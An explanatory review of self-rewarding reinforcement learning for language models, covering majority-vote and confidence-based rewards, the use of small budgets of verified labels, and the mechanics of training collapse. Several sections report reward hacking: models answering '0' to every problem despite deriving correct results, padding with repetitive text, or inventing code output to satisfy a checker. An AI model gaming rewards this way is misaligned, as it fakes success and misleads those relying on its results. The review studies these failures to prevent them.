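# Anchoring self-rewarding reinforcement learning with small budgets of verified labels

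## What does it mean to anchor self-rewarding training with verified labels?

Self-rewarding reinforcement learning trains a language model on rewards that come from the model's own outputs. The model answers a problem many times, a program scores some feature of those answers, such as how far they agree or how much probability the model put on them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This requires no correct answers, but the scores measure agreement or confidence rather than correctness, and a model that trains on them for long can collapse, growing more consistent while its accuracy falls. Anchoring the training means obtaining correct answers for a small part of the problems and using them to keep the reward tied to correctness. The number of labels needed depends a good deal on how they are used.

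### Rollouts, rewards and advantages

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples several complete responses, called rollouts, to the same problem. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout and compares it with a reference answer. The rollout earns a reward of 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not. Most of the work is on mathematics, where final answers are short and easy to compare.

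A reference answer of this kind is a verified label because it comes from outside the model and the training treats it as correct, though it will occasionally be wrong. A human judgement of a response, such as an essay, can also serve as a verified label, but it scores only that response. A reference answer can score any number of rollouts for its problem, including those the model produces a thousand steps later.

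Most of these studies turn rewards into updates with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward and measures each rollout against the prediction. GRPO drops the second network and measures each rollout against the other rollouts for the same problem. If $n$ rollouts earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

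$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

The advantage multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of every token in the rollout, so the update makes the whole rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Some variants subtract the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises distance from a reference model, but neither depends on where the reward comes from.

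When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of the rollouts earns 1, the formula gives each of those rollouts an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each of the others $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A rewarded rollout therefore gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts are rewarded. If one of eight is rewarded, it gets about +2.65, but if seven are, each gets only about +0.38. If all the rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. For this reason, *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) filters out problems with $p$ near 0 or 1.

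### Rewards that need no label

Nothing in the advantage formula requires the rewards to come from an answer key. The simplest substitute is a vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), and Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, whose method is Self-Rewarded Training, arrived at it at about the same time. With $a_i$ for the final answer of rollout $i$, the majority-vote reward is

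$$r_i=\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat a],\qquad \hat a=\text{the most frequent answer among } a_1,\dots,a_n .$$

The winning answer $\hat a$ is a pseudo-label because it takes the place of a verified label. As Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, the voting rule is a plurality rather than a strict majority, so three votes out of eight can win if no other answer gets more than two. Implementations also differ slightly. Zuo and colleagues draw 64 rollouts for the vote and train on 32 of them. Shafayat and colleagues use the same 32 rollouts for voting and training, count only votes from rollouts with a readable answer, and discard the problem if there are none.

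The other common rewards look at one rollout at a time and measure how concentrated the model's predictions were while it wrote. At each position $t$ of a rollout of length $T$, the model has a probability distribution $\pi_t$ over its whole vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which it draws the token $y_t$. Self-certainty, the reward that Zhao and colleagues use in their method Intuitor, is the average distance of $\pi_t$ from the uniform distribution $U$, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of distance:

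$$r=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, reward low entropy instead, entropy being the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is. Their reward comes in a token-level form,

$$r=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(\pi_t),$$

and in a sentence-level form (also "trajectory-level"),

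$$r=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_t(y_t),$$

which is just the average log-probability of the tokens that the model actually wrote. The name makes sense once one averages over many rollouts: without the division by length, the expected value is minus the entropy of the model's distribution over whole responses.

Rewarding self-certainty and rewarding low token entropy both favor peaked distributions, but self-certainty can grow without limit, while the entropy reward has a maximum because entropy cannot go below zero. For example, if a vocabulary has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, self-certainty is 0.51 and entropy is 0.33 (in natural logarithms). If the probabilities sharpen to 0.99 and 0.01, self-certainty triples to 1.61 and entropy falls to 0.06.

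*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods into "ensemble-based" rewards, which compare rollouts with one another, and "certainty-based" rewards, which measure confidence from the model's own probabilities. Voting, an ensemble-based method, needs final answers that a program can extract and match, which many tasks do not have, whereas a certainty-based reward can score any text.

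A model trained on such rewards alone can improve a lot at first. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 mathematics problems. Its score on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 54.4% to 61.2% with self-certainty and to 63.6% with either voting or verified answers. In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 45,000 problems and averaging its accuracy over a set of mathematics benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 19.0. Without labels, it reached 38.3 with self-certainty, 38.2 with voting, 37.6 with token entropy and 32.6 with sentence entropy. With all 45,000 labels, it reached 45.5. The best label-free result was therefore nearly three quarters of the improvement achieved with labels, and about seven points short of the full score. One hopes that a label budget, the limited number of verified labels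 that one can buy, will recover those seven points and give some protection against collapse.

### The hybrid reward

Semi-supervised learning is the general term for learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Semi-supervised RLVR applies it to rewards. In the formulation of Yang and colleagues, a rollout $y$ for a problem $x$ earns

$$R(y)=\begin{cases}R_{\text{verified}}(y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a verified label},\\ R_{\text{self}}(y) & \text{if it has none},\end{cases}$$

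where $R_{\text{self}}$ may be any of the rewards above. GRPO then treats all the rollouts alike. Since it compares a rollout only with others for the same problem, a self-certainty score never has to be set on one scale with a verified 0 or 1. Labelled and unlabelled problems affect each other only through the parameters that they both update.

To see what a label can change, suppose the model produces eight rollouts for a problem. Five end in the answer 12 and three in 15, which is correct. The standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{\tfrac58\cdot\tfrac38}\approx 0.484$ under either reward, and the advantages are as follows.

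| Reward | Share of rollouts rewarded | Advantage of each "12" | Advantage of each "15" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5 of 8 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Verified label | 3 of 8 | −0.77 | +1.29 |

The vote pushes the model towards the wrong answer and away from the right one, and the label reverses every sign. The reversal is exact only because the rollouts contain just two different answers. If the three minority rollouts had answered 15, 9 and 7, the vote would still give each of them −1.29, but the label would give +2.65 to the correct answer, 15, and −0.38 to every other rollout. The two rewards would then have the same sign for 9 and 7.

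If the correct answer were instead 20, which no rollout reached, every rollout would get a verified reward of zero and the problem would drop out of the update. That would still be an improvement, since the majority vote would have kept promoting 12. If 12 were correct, the vote and the label would give identical rewards, so the label would change nothing. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) make the general point in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that an update from majority votes differs from an update from reference answers only through the problems on which the majority is wrong. A label used directly as a reward therefore helps only on problems where the vote is wrong or will become wrong later in training, and the buyer does not know in advance which problems those are.

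Researchers studied reinforcement learning with rewards for only some of the experience before applying the idea to language models. Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) defined the problem in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, crediting earlier discussions by Christiano and by Amodei and colleagues. They considered agents such as robots, whose reward can be measured in a few "labeled" settings, such as a laboratory, but not in the many settings where they must later work. Their method inferred the missing reward from the agent's own successful behaviour in the labelled settings.

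### Five quantities that go by the name of "ratio"

Statements such as "with only 10% of the labels" are common in this literature, but they are harder to compare than they look because they can refer to at least five different quantities.

One measure of the budget is the number of labels, but a reported figure may count something else. The "limited data" in the title of the *SeRL* paper are 500 problem statements. The model writes new problems from these, and Fang and colleagues reward its answers to the new problems by majority vote, without an answer key. In *DE-Venus*, a software framework for this kind of training, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a business application with a budget of 500 labels.

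Another is the share of the problem pool that has labels. *DecomposeRL* (2026), on checking factual claims against documents, sets this share with a "supervision rate" between 0 and 1. The claims are split once, before training, so each one stays labelled or unlabelled throughout. The share depends on the denominator. The larger *TRAPO* run used 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, so 25% of its own pool was labelled. The paper's abstract gives 10% for the same run because it compares those labels with the 45,000 used in the fully supervised run.

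The share of labelled problems in each batch is a separate choice. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains on labelled problems alone at first, then builds each batch from a labelled part and an unlabelled part. For example, if a pool has 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems, uniform sampling puts about 32 labelled problems in a batch of 128. Fixing the number at 64 instead requires no new labels, but each labelled problem then appears three times as often as each unlabelled one. Filtering also changes the share. If a filter admits only a third of the 96 unlabelled problems in the uniform batch, labelled problems make up half of what remains.

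The weight in the loss determines how strongly a rollout of each kind moves the parameters. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) multiply the advantages from a pseudo-label by an estimate of the probability that the pseudo-label is right. With an estimate of 0.6, the +0.77 and −1.29 in the example shrink to +0.46 and −0.77, so the update is weaker but still in the wrong direction.

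Finally, a budget may count queries per training step. In most semi-supervised methods someone fixes the labelled set beforehand. Wang and colleagues instead choose problems for labelling as training goes on, after seeing the rollouts. With $n$ problems in each of $T$ batches and $q_t$ queries at step $t$, their constraint is

$$\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}q_t\le p,$$

and their experiments set $p$ at 20%. The constraint is on the average, so one step may use more than its share if another uses less. It also means that the number of queries grows with the length of the run: at 128 problems per batch, 100 steps allow 2,560 queries and 200 steps allow 5,120. A figure of 20% in this sense and a figure of 25% of a fixed pool may stand for very different bills.

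### Four uses of a label

The hybrid reward uses labels in the most direct way, by scoring each labeled problem's rollouts against its label. The other rollouts in the batch keep their original reward.

Labels can also be used to filter rewards on other problems. Comparing the model's votes with the labels shows which votes were right, and this helps identify signs of a reliable vote. Training can then be limited to the unlabelled problems that show the same signs. Zhu and colleagues look for these signs in the model's internal activations, whereas *TRAPO* uses changes in the pass rate on a problem over training. Filtering can also happen before training. One procedure in *DE-Venus* ranks an unlabelled pool by the model's uncertainty, collects labels for a few problems spread along the ranking, and uses them to set the thresholds that decide which problems to exclude, which to train on with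 self-generated rewards, and which to send to annotators.

Correction changes the size or sign of a self-generated reward, whereas a filter only decides whether to admit it. Suppose that on 100 labelled problems, the winning answer took about 60% of the model's votes and was right on 55. A trainer could then scale down the reward on every unlabelled problem with a similar vote. Wang and colleagues estimate reliability in a similar way. They train a small classifier on the labels acquired so far and use its output to rescale the advantages on unlabelled problems.

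Monitoring uses verified labels without including them in the training updates. Shafayat and colleagues suggest holding back a small labelled validation set and stopping training when accuracy on it peaks. These labels don't improve the reward, but they can show when it no longer tracks correctness, which can't be detected from the reward itself.

The same label can sometimes serve more than one of these uses. Wang and colleagues, for example, use each label both to score answers to its own problem and to help train the classifier that judges answers to the others. Monitoring is harder to combine with training, because once the model has trained on a label it may have learned that answer, and its accuracy on that problem is no longer a fair test. A team with 500 labels that reserves 100 for monitoring therefore has 400 left for training.

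## Why do models trained on their own rewards get worse?

Training on a majority vote reliably makes the most frequent answer even more frequent, whether or not that answer is correct. This explains the early gains well, but not by itself how a model can end up wrong on nearly every problem, as happens in long runs on large problem sets.

### What the vote does to a single problem

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that if gradient ascent maximises the majority-vote reward on one problem $x$, then $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ converges to 1, where $y^*$ is the model's most probable answer. If $y^*$ is wrong, the model ends up giving a wrong answer every time and earning full reward for it. This is called reward hacking, which means raising a reward without doing the task it stands for.

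The proof rests on some simplifications. Zhang and colleagues treat the model as a table with a separate adjustable number for each answer, so that training on one problem cannot affect another. They assume that the penalty for moving away from the reference model is negligible, that the learning rate is small, and that the sampled vote always goes to $y^*$. Only $y^*$ then earns a reward, and one step with learning rate $\eta$ raises its log-probability by approximately

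$$\eta\,\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\rVert^2 .$$

This increase is positive as long as the probability is below 1. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so the increases must shrink toward zero, and in a table of this kind that happens only as the probability approaches 1.

He and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a route that keeps the penalty. Their objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model. The best policy for such an objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the majority answer starts with probability $p$, complete optimisation against one fixed vote gives

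$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)},$$

which multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$ and $p=0.6$, the first round gives 0.80. If the new model then serves as the reference, further rounds give 0.92 and 0.97.

He et al. prove their theorem under two assumptions. "Majority stability" means that the answer that wins the first vote also wins every later vote, and "effective learning" means that every update raises that answer's probability. If both hold, the probability converges to 1 geometrically, with ratio $e^{-1/\beta}$, so the final model always gives the initial majority answer. The responses that lead to that answer keep their original relative probabilities. He et al. call this sharpening and extend the analysis to the certainty-based rewards.

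The ratio is better read as an upper limit on how fast the model changes than as a forecast, because real training takes one gradient step per vote and covers only part of the distance to $p'$. Real training also usually penalises distance from the starting model, not from the latest one, so in the example $p$ would stop at 0.80. In practice this gives little protection. Shafayat and colleagues give the penalty a weight of 0.001, which could still let the odds grow by a factor of $e^{1000}$.

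Majority stability is the more doubtful assumption. He et al. note that it holds with enough rollouts, but when two answers are almost equally likely, a vote among a few rollouts can easily pick the less likely one. If the answers have probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, the less likely one wins the majority 38% of the time with nine rollouts.

To observe sharpening directly, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on 25 randomly chosen MATH500 problems, one problem per run. Each run lasted 100 epochs and used the trajectory-level entropy reward, which is the average log-probability of the tokens in the whole response. They tracked the greedy answer, which the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. The greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model grew more confident in its original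 answer. In the two cases that improved, the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct from early on, while the greedy answer was still wrong. Training amplified the answer that scored best under the reward, which need not be the greedy one.

### Why sharpening alone does not explain collapse

Sharpening can raise accuracy a good deal without correcting any of the model's majority answers. Suppose a model's majority answer is right on 60 of 100 problems, with 60% of its rollouts correct on each. On the other 40, the majority answer is wrong and 20% of rollouts are correct. Its average accuracy is 44%. If the model learns to always give its initial majority answer, accuracy rises to 60%, because it no longer gives wrong answers to the first 60 problems.

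With less favourable numbers, accuracy falls. If the majority answer were correct on only 30 problems, and 30% of rollouts were correct on the other 70, accuracy would go from 39% to 30%. It could not fall further, because the 30 problems with a correct first vote would stay correct. Under the theorem, we should therefore expect a rise or a moderate fall in accuracy, followed by a plateau.

However, models can get worse over long runs. He and colleagues trained the same 1.7B model by majority vote on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, and tested it on three sets of American contest problems. At first it matched or beat a model trained on verified answers. Later, its majority-vote reward kept rising while its test accuracy fell. Its "reward accuracy", the share of rollouts whose self-generated reward agrees with the verified one, also fell.

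He and colleagues then varied the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, number of rollouts and KL penalty weight across five self-generated rewards. Some settings delayed the decline considerably, but nearly all the runs eventually degraded. When they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. They suggest that the limit is fundamental rather than an engineering problem. That is plausible, but they tuned only one small model, which isn't enough to establish it.

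Shafayat and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same problems. Test accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the final accuracy reached by training with verified answers, and then fell sharply. The self-generated reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped at the same time. On the easier MATH training set, accuracy declined only after more than two passes through the data. Taking the votes from the fixed starting model helped, as did training only on the easiest third of the problems, and neither remedy requires labels.

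The peak came after 600 steps, which at 16 problems per step cover 9,600 problems, little more than half of the set. The decline therefore began during the model's first pass, when most problems had contributed one update or none. Updates on some problems must have changed the answers to others, because repeated votes on the same problem cannot have caused the decline.

### The same answer to every problem

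After the collapse, Shafayat and colleagues read the model's outputs and found essentially random tokens followed by a "template" final answer that hardly depended on the problem. This behavior maximizes the majority-vote reward, because if every rollout for every problem ends in the same answer, every vote is unanimous and every rollout earns 1. A model that solves every problem correctly also earns 1 on every rollout, as does one that always repeats its initial majority answer to each problem, so the reward cannot distinguish the three. Shafayat and colleagues argue that we should expect training to find the constant answer when that is easier to learn than the mathematics.

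Zhang and colleagues had identified answering "0" to every mathematics problem as a way to exploit the vote. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports this behavior in Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science problems with 16 responses in each vote. The model's scores improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846, it gave 0 as its final answer to every problem.

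Rahman and colleagues show two of its rollouts. The first problem is to make a sucrose solution of a given concentration. The model correctly works out that this takes 68.4 g of sucrose, but gives 0 as its final answer. The second is to find the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against a resistance $k\omega$. The model correctly derives $\tau_0/k$, but again answers 0. Both rollouts earned the full reward because all the other rollouts for the same problem also ended in 0.

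The vote depends only on final answers, so the reward did not require the reasoning to change. This model could evidently still do the physics and chemistry in these two problems, whereas Shafayat and colleagues' model had stopped producing readable reasoning. An accuracy score would not distinguish the two cases.

A verified label would also come too late for the sucrose problem. A label can correct the model directly only while some rollouts still reach the right answer, because a problem on which every rollout is wrong contributes nothing to the update.

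### Other rewards, other failures

He et al. compared five self-generated rewards on the 1.7B model, after tuning the settings for each separately. Majority voting and self-certainty degraded most slowly, and neither collapsed within the first pass through the data.

Using the probability of the whole response as the reward made responses too short. This probability is the product of the token probabilities, so almost every added token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response has a probability of 0.00003. He and colleagues expect correcting for length to reduce the problem.

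The two entropy rewards do correct for length, and they failed in the opposite way, with the model filling its responses with repetitive text. Both rewards average entropy over the tokens, and a repeated phrase is very easy to predict, so repetition lowers the average and raises the reward. For example, if 100 tokens have a mean entropy of 0.5 and the model adds 100 almost perfectly predictable ones, the mean falls to about 0.25.

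The ranking of the rewards is less certain than these mechanisms. Rahman and colleagues found that self-certainty led to collapse in every setup they tested, while majority voting remained stable in a model specialised in mathematics. They used the same training settings for both rewards, which may explain part of the disagreement. Still, a reward that fails slowly after careful tuning may fail sooner in ordinary use.

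### Why small problem sets stay stable

Wrong votes alone do not seem to cause collapse, since training on a small set of problems can stay stable even when some votes are wrong. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k, from 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps with 32 problems in each batch. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more showed reward hacking. Across three random seeds, all of the 512-problem runs collapsed and none of the 32-problem runs did.

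Keeping the number of steps fixed makes the number of visits per problem very different.

| Problems in the set | Average visits to each problem in 600 steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | about 38 | Reward hacking |
| 16,384 | about 1.2 | Reward hacking |

The runs that did not collapse were therefore the ones in which the model saw the same problems most often. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of one contest, and they offer a likely reason. On a small set, the votes soon become unanimous, and unanimous votes give no gradient, so training more or less stops. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the rollouts still disagree.

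He and colleagues favour the explanation that a small set causes local overfitting and leaves the model's general behaviour alone. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, and about twice that on 512. A twofold difference is small given how different the outcomes were. The two explanations are also compatible, since a model whose gradients have vanished will not change much.

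The most informative run used 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answer was wrong. On each, a wrong answer made up more than 40% of 64 sampled responses. During training, the majority answer was right on one or two of the problems at a few early steps, and on none after step 100. The model's responses converged on these wrong answers, yet its accuracy on two contest benchmarks improved.

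A related experiment suggests how this could happen. He and colleagues trained the model on six problems, one per run, where the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong. Afterwards, the model correctly answered two other problems that it had previously got wrong. These test problems were a favourable choice, because they were the two that had improved when the model trained on them directly. But the result shows that reinforcing an error on one problem can sharpen a correct answer to another.

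### How long a model lasts

Models differ greatly in how long they can train on their own votes before getting worse. In He and colleagues' comparison on DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy fell to near zero by step 200, and Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. Reward accuracy stayed above 80% throughout for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already received further training on worked reasoning.

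He and colleagues use the timing of this collapse to measure the starting model. The "model collapse step" is the training step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Collapse is far along by then, because a wrong rollout that earns no reward counts as an agreement, so a figure below 1% means that nearly every rollout is earning a reward for a wrong answer. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary RLVR with verified answers. The collapse step predicted that gain at least as well as the usual test without training, which samples many solutions and checks whether any is correct.

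With settings chosen to hasten collapse, the seven models needed only 662 steps in total, or 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven with verified answers. Three of the models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112, so the correlation may largely reflect the gap between these two groups. The measure also requires reference answers, although He and colleagues describe it as needing no verified answers. The training uses none, but they define reward accuracy by comparison with the verified reward, which can't be computed without them.

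### What happens without the wrong votes

Wang and colleagues, whose method CARE chooses problems for labelling, first tested whether wrong votes cause the collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with GRPO under three conditions: verified labels, majority-vote pseudo-labels, and majority-vote pseudo-labels with the wrong ones masked. Masking requires the correct answer to every problem, so it doesn't reduce the labelling needed and is useful only for diagnosis.

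Performance improved at first and then deteriorated quickly with unmasked pseudo-labels, but remained stable when the wrong ones were masked. Masking excluded the problems where the model's vote was wrong from training, without supplying the correct answers. If a model starts to answer 0 everywhere, its votes become wrong on almost all problems, so masking removes those problems instead of letting them reward the change.

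In the unmasked runs, pseudo-label accuracy declined steadily before performance fell sharply, so it gives an earlier sign of trouble. Wang and colleagues describe a loop in which wrong votes teach the model wrong answers, which lead to more wrong votes. The decline in accuracy is also direct evidence against majority stability. If the answer that first won the vote kept winning on every problem, the share of correct pseudo-labels would stay roughly constant, but in these runs votes that had been right became wrong.

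The masking experiment is strong evidence that training on wrong votes drives the collapse. But He and colleagues' run on 32 wrongly answered problems shows that such votes can be harmless, so the damage must depend on more than how many there are. In particular, it must depend on whether the errors on different problems push the model's parameters in the same direction.

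## Which errors in the self-generated reward do the damage?

Each training step updates one shared set of parameters with the sum of the gradients from many problems, so an error on one problem can cancel errors on others or add to them. Two papers from October 2026 study this. Wilson and colleagues measure how wrong votes combine within a batch, and *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) models how initially unrelated errors can line up over a long run.

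### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let $G_{\text{gold}}$ be the batch update computed from verified answers, and $G_{\text{mv}}$ the update computed from majority votes on the same rollouts. Wilson and colleagues split the second into a part along the first and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{mv}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}}+E_\perp .$$

The number $\beta$ is the shrinkage, the share of the verified update that the votes fail to deliver. The misdirection is the relative size of the rest, $R_\perp=\lVert E_\perp\rVert/\lVert G_{\text{gold}}\rVert$. With $\beta=0.3$ and no misdirection, training goes the right way at 70% of the speed, and a higher learning rate would make up the difference. A higher learning rate cannot repair misdirection, which moves the model somewhere that verified answers would not have taken it. The cosine between the two updates, which is 1 if they point the same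 way and 0 if they are at right angles, is

$$\cos(G_{\text{mv}},G_{\text{gold}})=\frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+R_\perp^2}} .$$

How large $R_\perp$ becomes depends on how the errors add up. If $B$ vectors of typical length $s$ point in unrelated directions, the length of their sum grows only as $\sqrt B$, as in a random walk. If they share even a weak common direction, it eventually grows as $B$. The general rule is

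$$\Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{B}v_i\Big\rVert^2=B\,s^2\,\bigl(1+(B-1)\bar\rho\bigr),$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the mean pairwise alignment, roughly the average cosine between two of the vectors.

Suppose now that the vote is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ problems in a batch. For each of these, take the difference between the gradient from the vote and the gradient from the verified answer, and keep the part at right angles to $G_{\text{gold}}$. Let these errors have typical size $s_e$ and mean alignment $\rho_e$, and let $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ be the same quantities for the verified gradients. Applying the rule to both sums and taking the square root of their ratio gives

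$$R_\perp=\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\rho_e+\varepsilon B\rho_e)}{1-\rho_g+B\rho_g}}\,.$$

If the error coherence $\rho_e$ is zero, misdirection vanishes as the batch grows, no matter how often the vote is wrong, but if $\rho_e$ is positive, misdirection never falls below $\varepsilon\,(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$ at any batch size.

For example, suppose the vote is wrong on 40% of problems, the errors are as large as the verified gradients, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to a value that Wilson and colleagues measured.

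| Problems in the batch | Misdirection if the errors are unrelated | Misdirection if the errors are as coherent as the verified gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 2,048 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.40 |

A wrong majority vote has little influence even on its own problem. Wilson and colleagues found that with 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems in the batch account for the rest. In the first batch of their main run, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer but at least one correct rollout. On 82% of these, the update from votes still made correct answers more likely, to a first-order approximation.

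### Majority-vote errors in five models

Wilson and colleagues compared rewards on identical rollouts by storing a compressed gradient for every rollout and reweighting these gradients under each reward. Most of a problem's gradient is specific to that problem, so even two verified updates from different problems have a cosine far below 1. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the problems into halves and tested whether the vote-based gradient from one half aligns with the verified gradient from the other half as well as the two halves' verified gradients align with each other. They also estimated the cosine for an unlimited batch by correcting for the noise from sampling a finite number of problems.

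| Model | Verified vs. verified | Votes vs. verified | Votes vs. verified, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 |

Values slightly above 1 are due to sampling error. All five 95% intervals include 1, though the intervals for the two Llama models are wide, from about 0.93 to 1.07.

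In the first batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was right on only about a third of the problems, but the errors were no more aligned with each other than those from random rewards. On problems with a wrong majority, the mean cosine between two errors was 0.0002, compared with 0.0007 with random rewards and 0.0066 between two verified gradients.

These comparisons leave out problems on which every rollout is wrong, because a verified reward gives no gradient there. Voting still gives one. In that first batch, 92 of the 256 problems had no verified gradient. When Wilson and colleagues put them back, misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75, although the corrected cosine stayed at 0.985. On a hard set of problems, voting therefore moves the model a good deal in ways that verified training would not, even if that movement has no consistent direction at first.

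### The same error rate with different effects

If each verified reward $r$ flips between 0 and 1 with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)r$. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant, so the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{gold}}$. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random should therefore slow training to 60% of its speed without changing its direction.

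Wilson and colleagues checked this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and then flipped the same share of rewards using a rule common to all problems. The rule marked the longest correct rollouts wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, so it favoured short rollouts on every problem. At a 20% error rate, the corrected cosine with the verified update was 1.01 for random flips and 0.287 for flips by the shared rule. At 31%, the shared rule gave −0.129, so training would move slightly away from correct answers. A negative cosine requires $\beta$ to exceed 1, so a shared error can cancel the verified signal as well as redirect it.

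Rewards that people use in practice lie between these extremes. A reward model trained on human preferences gave 0.982 on the same rollouts, and self-certainty gave 0.902, or 0.969 after correcting for response length. Even corrected, self-certainty reached only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models. Self-certainty favours confident text on every problem, whereas the majority vote differs from the verified reward only where the majority is wrong.

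A cosine describes only one step, but full training runs show the same contrast. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers and added chosen errors to an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50%, on either correct or incorrect answers, delayed learning but barely changed final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also only delayed learning, because the model learned to avoid that format.

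Accepting wrong answers by a fixed rule did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the true sum, nearly every rollout earned the reward by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off well below that reached with a perfect checker. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy also levelled off. When the word was "python", the model began to write code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Both words create an error shared by all problems, so the damage depends on more than coherence. It also depends on whether the behaviour that earns the false reward interferes with the task, as giving the same final answer to every problem plainly does.

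The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of damage in these experiments. A checker that accepted very few wrong answers at the start could still cause complete collapse, because training made those answers common. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) corrupted rewards on synthetic arithmetic problems and similarly found that, at a fixed amount of error, rewarding wrong answers hurt more than failing to reward right ones. They also found that tying the reward more closely to the model's own predictions strengthened correct updates when the majority answer was right and wrong updates when it was not.

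Tan and colleagues add that random errors can also make training collapse if there are enough of them. This is consistent with the formula. At a 45% flip rate, the expected update is a tenth of the verified one but the noise is just as large, and at 50% the expected update is zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty verifiers, accordingly treats one reported collapse at 50% flips as a failure to learn.

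The distinction also limits what reassuring results about noisy rewards can show. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tests noise in the rewards for programming problems, including a kind that corrupts every test result for a problem at once. However, it draws new noise each time a problem comes up, so the errors are unrelated across problems and over time, which is the harmless case in Wilson and colleagues' formula. The paper states that this does not model a verifier with persistent blind spots.

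*Checking the Checkers* distinguishes random label flips from wrong labels that follow the model's own errors, and classes the second kind as destructive. Majority votes follow the model's own errors by construction, yet Wilson and colleagues found that they did not harm the direction of early updates. A better distinction seems to be between errors specific to one problem and errors common to many.

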